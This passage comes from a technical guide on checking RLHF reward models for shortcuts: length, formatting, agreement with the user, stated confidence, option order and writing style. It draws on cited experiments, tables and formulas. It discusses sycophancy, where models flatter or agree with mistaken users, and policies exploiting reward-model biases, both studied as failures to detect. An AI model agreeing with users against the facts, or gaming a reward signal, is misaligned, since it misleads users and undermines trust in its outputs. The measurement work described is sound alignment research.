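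### A sequence of checks

These checks are listed roughly in order of the resources they need, from least to most. A reviewer who has only a benchmark average should ask for the results of steps 4 to 6, which test the reward model on the responses it will score.

1. Run a public reward model through the scoring code on a public test. A result far below the published one suggests an error such as a wrong chat template.
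2. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs, and report the number of prompts and the margin of error. Use about 800 independent pairs for any category where a difference of a few points would change the decision.
3. Run RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and report every category as well as the average. Look at the weakest category and the hard pairs first.
4. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred training prompts from the policy that will be trained, and have annotators compare them. For PPO, include pairs of a very good response and an average one, since accuracy on such pairs predicted PPO results best in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.
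5. Calculate how far apart the scores are for responses to the same prompt. Then read the pairs that the reward model gets wrong by the largest gaps, because training will reward those mistakes most.
6. Select the best of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses, and have people or an automatic check rate the selections. If quality falls as the number of candidates grows, fix the reward model before training with it.
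7. Train briefly with the new reward model and with the existing one, using the same settings, and have people compare the policies without knowing which is which. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, recommend at least two reference policies for checking a bias fix, since scores on a fixed test set cannot prove that the fix worked. Two policies are useful here as well, because the best reward model can depend on the policy.
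8. Repeat step 4 with responses from the trained policy. If accuracy has dropped, collect new comparisons before training further.

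## Checking for a preference for length

Length is the easiest shortcut to look for, because a program can count the words in an answer without judging the answer's quality. The results are harder to interpret, because a longer answer may score higher for its extra words or for the information in them.

### How the preference gets in

Annotators choose the longer answer somewhat more often than the shorter one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, tested reward models on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The chosen response was longer in 58% of the pairs and shorter in 40%. Long answers are often better because they have room for a reason, an example or a step that a shorter answer leaves out. But annotators who have no time to check the content may also mistake length for effort, and the preference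 pair looks the same either way.

Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of pairs, and that a reward model can see only which answer is longer. All it can learn is a fixed bonus $b$ for the longer one. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(b) = -0.6\,\log\sigma(b) \;-\; 0.4\,\log\sigma(-b)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(b) = 0.6$, which gives $b = \ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. This bonus lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.673, so length is a weak guide to what people prefer. The bonus can still have a large effect on a policy. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 58.

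A real reward model also scores the content of an answer. Suppose that in half of the pairs the extra words add information and the longer answer wins 75% of the time, while in the other half they are padding and it wins 45% of the time. The longer answer still wins 60% overall. A reward model that can distinguish information from padding learns to add 1.10 to the longer answer's reward when the extra words are informative and subtract 0.20 when they are padding. One that can't adds 0.41 in both cases, which is too little for the informative answers and too much for the padded ones. The preference for length is therefore strongest where the reward model is worst at recognizing content.

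Written criteria can introduce the same preference without any human comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study of reinforcement learning with rubrics, in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Among answers to the same prompt, longer ones met more of these criteria, while criteria that require something to be absent showed no such link.

### How much of the reward was length in 2023

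Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on three public datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack has technical answers from StackExchange, judged by upvotes instead of annotators. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one response when told to be helpful and the other when told to be unhelpful.

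| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Bonus from length alone, by the formula above | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
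| Total gain in score from PPO | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT has the weakest tilt toward long answers but the strongest correlation between score and length. Correlation measures how closely the scores follow length, so even a small bonus for length can produce a strong correlation when the reward model has learned little else. The reward model was right on 61.5% of WebGPT pairs, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer.

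Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap for each training pair over several epochs. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward model never learned to rank those pairs confidently. The longer answer was usually the preferred one in pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer was usually preferred in pairs it ranked confidently but wrongly. They concluded that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, can dominate training.

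The last three rows of the table come from sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide. Suppose short answers score an average of 0.20 before training and 0.25 after, while long answers go from 1.00 to 1.05. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average rises from 0.36 to 0.89. Only 0.05 of that 0.53 gain comes from better scores at a given length, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

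The 2% share for WebGPT is uncertain because the answers from before and after training had few lengths in common. In a run with three times the KL penalty, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, the share was 15%. The 53% share for Stack may overstate how much that reward model had learned about quality, because the starting answers were already close to the length limit and had less score to gain from extra words.

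The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $L$ is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 78 tokens would receive a reward of 0.5, and an answer of exactly 156 would receive 1, regardless of its content. The table shows how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred each method's answers to those of the starting model. Average lengths in tokens are in parentheses.

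| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the top two rows are indistinguishable. The simulated annotators may favor length, but this can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the formula won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy reached its target by adding description. The drop on WebGPT and RLCD without the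 penalty fits that explanation.

The experiment shows that a higher win rate after RLHF is poor evidence that a reward model has learned to measure anything besides length, though it doesn't prove that the learned reward models measured only length.

The direction of the preference also depended on what the annotators were judging. When the team trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation with length was about −0.3, probably because a short refusal is often the harmless response.

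### Correlation over all answers

The quickest check on a current reward model is to score every answer in a benchmark and correlate the scores with length. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this for 33 reward models on RewardBench in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The average absolute correlation was 0.29. The correlation was negative for some models, which gave higher scores to shorter answers.

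This pooled correlation mixes answers to different prompts, which can produce a strong link where no preference exists. Suppose that a reward model scores three answers to a factual question and three to a request for an essay:

| Prompt | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 20 | 1.0 |
| Factual question | 40 | 0.8 |
| Factual question | 60 | 0.6 |
| Essay | 300 | 3.0 |
| Essay | 350 | 2.8 |
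| Essay | 400 | 2.6 |

For both prompts, the shortest answer scores highest. But the correlation between length and score over all six answers is 0.94, because the essays are longer and have higher scores. Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so the two-point difference between the groups may mean nothing.

The same issue can make a reward model appear to prefer short answers. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and averaged the scores in each group. Standard reward models gave clearly lower scores to the longer solutions. But hard problems need longer solutions, and a reward model may give a lower score to any solution to a hard problem. The result is suggestive, but comparing solutions to the same problem would be a firmer test.

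### Correlation within each prompt

A better check is to sample many answers to each prompt, calculate the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt, and average the results. This matches how best-of-n selection uses the scores.

The pooled and within-prompt correlations can lead to different conclusions. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein and colleagues had five reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 chat prompts from AlpacaEval. The pooled correlation averaged 0.32 across the reward models, ignoring the sign. The within-prompt correlation for the same answers averaged 0.10, so most of the apparent preference for length came from comparing answers to different prompts.

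A within-prompt correlation can still mislead. The longer answers to a prompt may be more complete, so a positive correlation may partly reflect quality. A correlation near zero can hide two effects that cancel out, such as a bonus for length and a penalty for rambling. A language model with only 1 billion parameters wrote the 64 answers, so some of the long ones may well have rambled. Averaging across prompts can also hide a preference if the correlation is positive for some prompts and negative for others.

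Developers who have labeled pairs can instead compare the reward model's accuracy when the chosen answer is longer with its accuracy when the chosen answer is shorter. Zhao and colleagues did this with a standard reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter backbone. The model was right on 80% of pairs where the longer answer was chosen and 59% of pairs where the shorter one was. This gap was not visible in its overall accuracy of 71%, because the longer answer was chosen in most of the test pairs.

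Reporting only the difficult half of such a test exaggerates the problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test set of style conflicts in *BiasReducer* from Arena Human Preference 140K, a collection of human preferences. Five reward models picked the preferred answer in only 20% to 51% of pairs. A 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model picked it in 22.9%.

Testing a reward model only on pairs where style and preference conflict can lower its score even if the model matches what most users prefer. If 60% of users would prefer the longer answer in each of 100 pairs, and each pair gets one vote, about 40 votes will go to the shorter answer. A reward model that always sides with the majority would score 0% on a test built from those 40 pairs. Low scores are still a warning sign, but interpreting them requires scores on a matching set of pairs in which style and preference agree.

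### Making one answer longer

The most direct test changes an answer's length but not its correctness. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is asked to change. If the original answer contains typos and the longer version scores higher, some of the increase may come from the corrections.

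Their remedy is to rewrite twice. The language model lengthens a short answer, then shortens the result, and the researcher compares the two rewrites:

$$\text{effect of length} = R(\text{lengthened}) - R(\text{lengthened, then shortened})$$

Suppose the original answer scores 1.0, the lengthened version 1.5, and the version shortened again 1.4. A single rewrite would suggest that length adds 0.5 points. The double rewrite suggests that length adds only 0.1 and tidier writing the other 0.4.

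Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is correct under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute under study. Rewrites for length may not meet the first condition, because lengthening can introduce a false statement while shortening can remove a necessary step, so the rewrites should be checked for correctness.

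Fein and colleagues used a single rewrite for their main length test, on word problems from the grade-school mathematics set GSM8K:

1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tried each problem 100 times. The researchers kept one correct solution and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words.
2. The same model rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context but the same final answer. The longer versions averaged 477 words.
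3. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the short correct one, and then with the long correct one.

If length had no effect, the correct solution would win equally often in both versions. The table gives these results next to the correlations for the same reward models. DeBERTa is an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project, and the other four are recent and much more accurate.

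| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.06 | 0.37 |

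DeBERTa prefers longer solutions. It did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length, so its score of 83.7% when the correct solution was lengthened comes from the extra words and is not evidence that it can judge mathematics. Lengthening the correct solution had the opposite effect on the four recent reward models, which chose the wrong solution more often, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

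A reward model that adds points for correctness can still score a long correct solution below a short wrong one. Suppose it adds 0.4 points for correctness and subtracts 0.6 for an extra 300 words. Other things equal, a short correct solution scores 0.4 points above the short wrong one, but a correct solution that is 300 words longer scores 0.2 points below the short wrong one.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they didn't compare versions of the same reward model trained with and without that curation. Part of the penalty may also be reasonable, because few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem and the Llama model may have made mistakes while rewriting. But a reward model for mathematics should not prefer a wrong answer because it is shorter.

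Lengthening the wrong solution too would make the test more informative. If both solutions' scores drop by the same amount, the cause is probably length or the rewriter's style. If only the correct solution's score drops, the rewriting has probably damaged that solution.

### Why the results can have opposite signs

The four recent reward models penalized length in the arithmetic test, but their pooled correlations on RewardBench 2 are positive, at 0.27 to 0.37 for the three with 8 billion parameters. The pooled figures include differences between prompts, as in the essay example above. For example, the Allen Institute model's correlation is 0.37 across RewardBench 2 but −0.06 among answers to the same chat prompt.

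The arithmetic test is also unusual because its long solutions are nearly three times their original length. When the same reward models scored 64 ordinary solutions to each of 807 other GSM8K questions, the four recent models had within-prompt correlations between length and score of −0.02 to 0.03. These models seem to have almost no length preference among solutions of normal length, but to give clearly lower scores to heavily padded ones.

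The correlation between length and score also depends on the kind of task. For the three Skywork models, it was slightly positive among chat answers to the same prompt, from 0.07 to 0.13, and almost zero on the mathematics questions. A developer should measure length preference separately for each kind of prompt, because a bonus for long chat answers and a penalty for long solutions could cancel out in a single average.

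### The shape of the curve

A correlation also reduces the relationship between length and score to one number, although an extra 50 words may affect the score much more in a short answer than in a long one. To measure how the score changes with length, Zhao and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. With no other input, the network learns to predict the average score at each length.

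| Length of answer | Change in score with length |
|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | Rises almost in a straight line |
| 100 to 200 tokens | Rises more slowly, with some fluctuation |
| Over 200 tokens | No clear pattern |

We would expect this if extra words usually add something to a short answer but often add nothing to a long one. The flat part could also have a simpler cause, such as too few long answers in the data to reveal a pattern. The curve combines different prompts, so it has the same weakness as a pooled correlation. It also describes one reward model trained on Anthropic's older conversations, and it may flatten at a quite different length for long reports or programs.

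Even so, the result is a good reason to check the relationship between length and reward separately within bands of length. A reward model with a steep bonus for length below 100 tokens and none above 200 could show only a modest overall correlation between the two, but training would still strongly push a policy that starts with very short answers to lengthen them.

### When length is a sign of quality

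Some researchers doubt that a reward model should ignore length. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to reward, since longer answers can be more informative. Zhao and colleagues, who designed a method to remove the preference for length, call it an open question whether human preferences are independent of length. They point out that people often rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer.

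Some methods for removing the preference, including *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that true quality doesn't vary with length on average. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* therefore treats any trend in the scores with length as bias. In the earlier example, where half of the longer answers contained more information, subtracting that trend would also remove reward that those answers deserved.

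In a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, two methods of weakening the link between a reward model's score and answer length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. A correlation of zero between score and length is therefore the wrong target for a general assistant.

Fein and colleagues' narrower goal is that extra words alone should never make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer. For open-ended requests, where no answer is simply correct, a developer can check something close to this with two small sets of answer pairs. In the first set, the longer answer adds only repetition and should score lower than the shorter one. In the second, the longer answer adds something the user needs and should score higher. A reward model that always favors long answers fails the first set, and one that always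 penalizes them fails the second.

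## Checking for other shortcuts

Developers can test for other shortcuts as they do for length, by varying one surface feature while keeping the content of an answer fixed. They can vary formatting, agreement with the user, stated confidence or the order of the options in a question. The writing style of a particular language model is harder to isolate, and researchers find some shortcuts only by searching the data or the scores without a specific shortcut in mind.

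### Formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected answers from seven language models, selected those with a given feature, such as bold text, and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. This gave 200 pairs per feature, with the same content in both versions. A judge that ignores the feature should choose each version about half the time. With 200 pairs, any result between 43% and 57% is consistent with no preference. The table shows how often five judges chose the version with the feature.

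| Judge | Bold (%) | List (%) | Emoji (%) | Link (%) | Affirmative tone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic, generative | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX, single score | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias, single score | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM, attribute heads | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

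OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce several known biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists. The extra training did not address bias toward lists.

Like accuracy, these percentages don't show how large the bonus is, so a developer should also compare the average score gap with the gap between right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4 chose the answer with worse content because of its formatting.

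A small amount of biased data is enough to create such a preference. The team took a set of about 71,600 preference pairs, removed the examples with bold text or lists, and added pairs in which only the chosen response had one of these features. Adding roughly 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51.0% to 71.5%. Raising the share to 0.7% brought the preference to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%.

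These conditions made the shortcut unusually easy to learn, because the two responses in each added pair differed in nothing else and no other pairs contradicted them. Still, a developer who read 200 random pairs from a dataset where 0.14% of pairs were of this kind would have about a three in four chance of seeing none of them.

People's votes also favor formatting. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that headings, lists and bold text raised a response's win rate on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by 19 percentage points, after controlling for length. Recent reward models vary in how well they avoid favoring formatting, as shown by the gap between the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

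### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts call for a correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how well each matched the user's beliefs. They then predicted the annotators' choices with

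$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This simple model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped a response. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

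The team also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction 95% of the time. That comparison is lopsided, because the persuasive reply was the best of 4,096 samples and the correction gave no explanation. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the persuasive reply usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. Some of these errors may therefore reflect missing knowledge.

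Fein and colleagues ruled out most of that explanation by keeping only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a hint. They then added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, and checked which answer scored highest.

| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion (%) | Chooses the right answer when the user suggests it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
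| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The second column is a control. The Skywork Llama model switched away from the right answer in 10.7% of cases even though the user had just endorsed it. The user's extra sentence seems to disturb the model's ranking whichever answer it names, which may explain part of the 30.8%. This effect can't explain much of the Allen Institute model's 58.3%. The subject also matters, since the Skywork Llama model followed 51.0% of wrong suggestions in grade-school mathematics but only 11.7% on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

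It is less clear how much annotators are to blame. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much each response agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. For each set, they took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

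| Comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable because the user was right. The Chatbot Arena votes on invalid moral claims are a clear exception. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even reasonable votes may teach a reward model to reward agreement in general, if many of the claims it is trained on are valid. Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries and aims to capture diverse values, shows that the preference is not inevitable.

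The criteria given to automated judges may also encourage inappropriate agreement. The same team trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with judges whose criteria emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with criteria that played down those values. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

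In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue that most sycophancy appears before preference training. They tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

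This is good evidence against blaming preference data for everything, but weaker evidence about reward models, because the three families used DPO or a similar method, with no separate reward model in the preference stage. A reward model can also be at fault for failing to correct a habit it didn't create. Sharma and colleagues made this argument about Claude 2, which was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. If its reward model had strongly penalized sycophancy, training should have removed the sycophancy.

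### Stated confidence

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" should have opposite effects on right and wrong answers. It makes a right answer slightly less useful, but it warns the user that a wrong answer may need checking. Writing $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, Fein and colleagues give the ranking that a reward model with some knowledge of the subject should produce:

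$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A fixed penalty for hedging cannot produce this ranking. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1.4 for a hedge, whether or not the answer is correct.

| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Sound scores | Scores with a fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra, stated directly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Canberra, with a hedge | 0.7 | −0.4 |
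| Sydney, with a hedge | 0.3 | −1.4 |
| Sydney, stated directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The confident wrong answer now scores higher than the hedged right one. A smaller penalty of 0.5 would put those two in the right order, but it would still favor "Sydney" stated directly over "Sydney" with a hedge. A fixed bonus for hedging would wrongly favor "Canberra" with a hedge over "Canberra" stated directly. The reward model can do better than ignoring the hedge only if it treats the hedge differently depending on whether the answer is right.

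To test this, Fein and colleagues compared direct answers with versions that opened with a hedge, using questions from four public datasets. When they hedged only the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five reward models. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On grade-school mathematics, each of the five models preferred the hedged right answer to the direct wrong one in only 25% to 47% of comparisons.

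The models usually did worse when both answers were wrong. The Skywork Llama model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, scored the hedged version higher on 0.7% of mathematics questions and at most 10.0% of questions in the other datasets. But the Allen Institute model favored the hedged answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA.

If the penalty for hedging reflected the reward model's knowledge, it should be weaker on questions the model gets wrong. For the Skywork Llama model, it was only slightly weaker. When that model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. When it had ranked them incorrectly, the range was 87% to 100%.

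Another version of the test adds "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to an answer and records which label gets the highest score from the reward model. A well-calibrated reward model would favor high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. The rank correlation between the favored label and correctness was only 0.35 for the best of the five models and almost zero for DeBERTa.

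Preference data can favor either hedging or confidence. Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points in Anthropic's data, and that giving a definitive, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points in data from Reddit. In PRISM, a dataset with many conversations about controversial topics, asserting a definitive opinion lowered the win rate by 8 points. Developers should therefore test hedging separately on factual questions and on matters of opinion.

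### Answer order and familiar writing styles

Even a model that scores one response at a time can be sensitive to the order of the options in a question. Fein and colleagues tested this by listing the possible answers in the prompt and moving the correct one from first to last. The response stayed the same, so accuracy should not have changed.

On grade-school math, the gap between first and last place was 37.2 percentage points for DeBERTa, 24.3 for the Skywork Llama model and 4.4 for the smallest Skywork model. The Skywork Llama model's gap was 1.8 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and zero on a collection of reasoning tasks. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the four newer models generally favored the first. A developer whose training prompts contain lists of options should shuffle the options and check that the scores stay the same.

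Writing style is harder to test because nobody can remove it from a text the way they can remove bold type. Fein and colleagues instead measured how typical a response is of a particular language model $m$. They calculated the log-probability that $m$ gives the response, divided by its length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other models:

$$\Delta s_m = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \text{median over the other models}$$

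A positive value means that the text is more predictable to $m$ than to the other models. The subtraction matters because plain, common text is predictable to every model.

They then correlated this measure with reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1 in size, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The four newer models mostly gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models.

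These results don't show a simple pattern of reward models favoring text like their own backbone's. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with that backbone's style, compared with 0.24 with Qwen2.5-7B's. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may also simply be better than text typical of Llama 2. And the correlations pool responses to different prompts, which can mislead here as it does for length. Comparing responses of roughly equal quality to the same prompt would be a stronger test.

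There is better evidence that reward models inherit values from their backbones. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares the words that reward models score highly. Those built on Llama favor words about individual freedom and achievement (agency), while those built on Google's Gemma favor words about love and connection (communion). The same difference appears in the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any reward training. In their work on causal representations, Yang and colleagues warn that a reward model can also inherit and amplify irrelevant signals in the supervised model's hidden states. A developer who finds an unexplained preference should therefore check whether it also appears in a reward model trained on the same data with a different backbone.

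### Finding shortcuts that nobody has listed

All of these tests start with a suspicion. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds features in preference data without a list of candidates:

1. **Find recurring differences.** A program converts both responses in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each input with only a few active features, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. An average pair uses four of them.
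2. **Name them.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its measured values.
3. **Relate them to the votes.** A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

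Some of the strongest effects are ones few people would have thought to test. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and voters often chose toxic content instead. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainable or eco-friendly options lowered the win rate by 34 points. In Anthropic's data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points, so mixing that data with LMArena votes gives a reward model conflicting training signals about refusals.

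The features captured about two thirds of the improvement over chance that an ordinary reward model achieved. Of the annotators' written explanations for their choices, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the method shows only correlations, and the researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method also describes the data rather than the reward model. To examine the model, a developer could repeat the third step with the reward model's choices in place of the human votes, then look for features whose effect has grown.

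*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes a related approach, compressing preference data into written principles that people can inspect for bias.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. Sorting the scores shows which answers each model scores highest and lowest. For two reward models from the same developer, the top answers were forms of "love" for the one built on Gemma and "freedom" for the one built on Llama.

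More worryingly, some reward models ranked ordinary words for gay people, Black people and Jews near the bottom, alongside slurs and words for violent crimes. A likely reason is that these ordinary words appear more often in the rejected responses of safety data, so the models learned to penalize the words themselves.

Christian and colleagues also had the reward models score words as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. Common words tended to score higher on both this question and the one about the greatest thing, even though a good answer to one might be a poor answer to the other. After the team allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the effect of word frequency was still significant in five of the ten reward models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Scoring a whole vocabulary takes little compute because each answer is one token long. But a one-word answer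 is very different from a normal response, so a low score for a word is a reason to test full answers that contain it.

### Simple and entangled shortcuts

Some shortcuts occupy a single direction in the final hidden state, meaning that the feature shifts it in roughly the same way whatever the question. In the earlier example with three numbers, suppose hedging always lowers the first number by 2. The head multiplies that number by 0.4, so every hedged answer loses 0.8 points, whether it is right or wrong. Length and hedging can work like this because a model can detect them from the response alone.

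Fein and colleagues checked this with pairs of contrasting examples, such as hedged and direct answers. They trained a linear classifier on the examples' hidden states to tell the two groups apart, removed the direction it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Contrast | Reward model | First classifier | After removing one direction |
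|---|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |
| Long and short answers | Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |
| Hedged and direct answers | Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.931 | 0.561 |
| Correct option in different positions | Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.935 | 0.524 |
| Agreement with wrong and right users | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.613 | 0.489 |
| Model styles | Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.669 | 0.621 |

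For most of the simple features, the first classifier separated the groups well and the second did little better than guessing. The smallest Skywork model is an exception. It seems to encode length along several directions, so a shortcut that is simple in one reward model can be more complicated in another.

Whether agreeing with the user is a fault depends on the user's claim, the response and the truth, so it can't be judged from a phrase in the response alone. The hidden states appear to represent agreement with a mistaken user much like agreement with a correct one, so removing the direction for agreement would also remove helpful agreement.

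Style probably resists for a different reason: it consists of many small habits of wording, tone and layout that also carry content. The evidence for this is weaker. In four of the five reward models, removing one direction lowered the style score to about 0.53, close to guessing, just as it did for hedging. Style differs mainly in that the first classifier did less well, scoring 0.66 to 0.85.

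## What a policy does with the shortcuts

A reward model that adds only a few tenths of a point for length or a confident tone can make that trait appear in most of the policy's answers, because of the form of the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective.

### From a small bonus to a habit

For each prompt, the policy that maximizes the objective has an exact formula:

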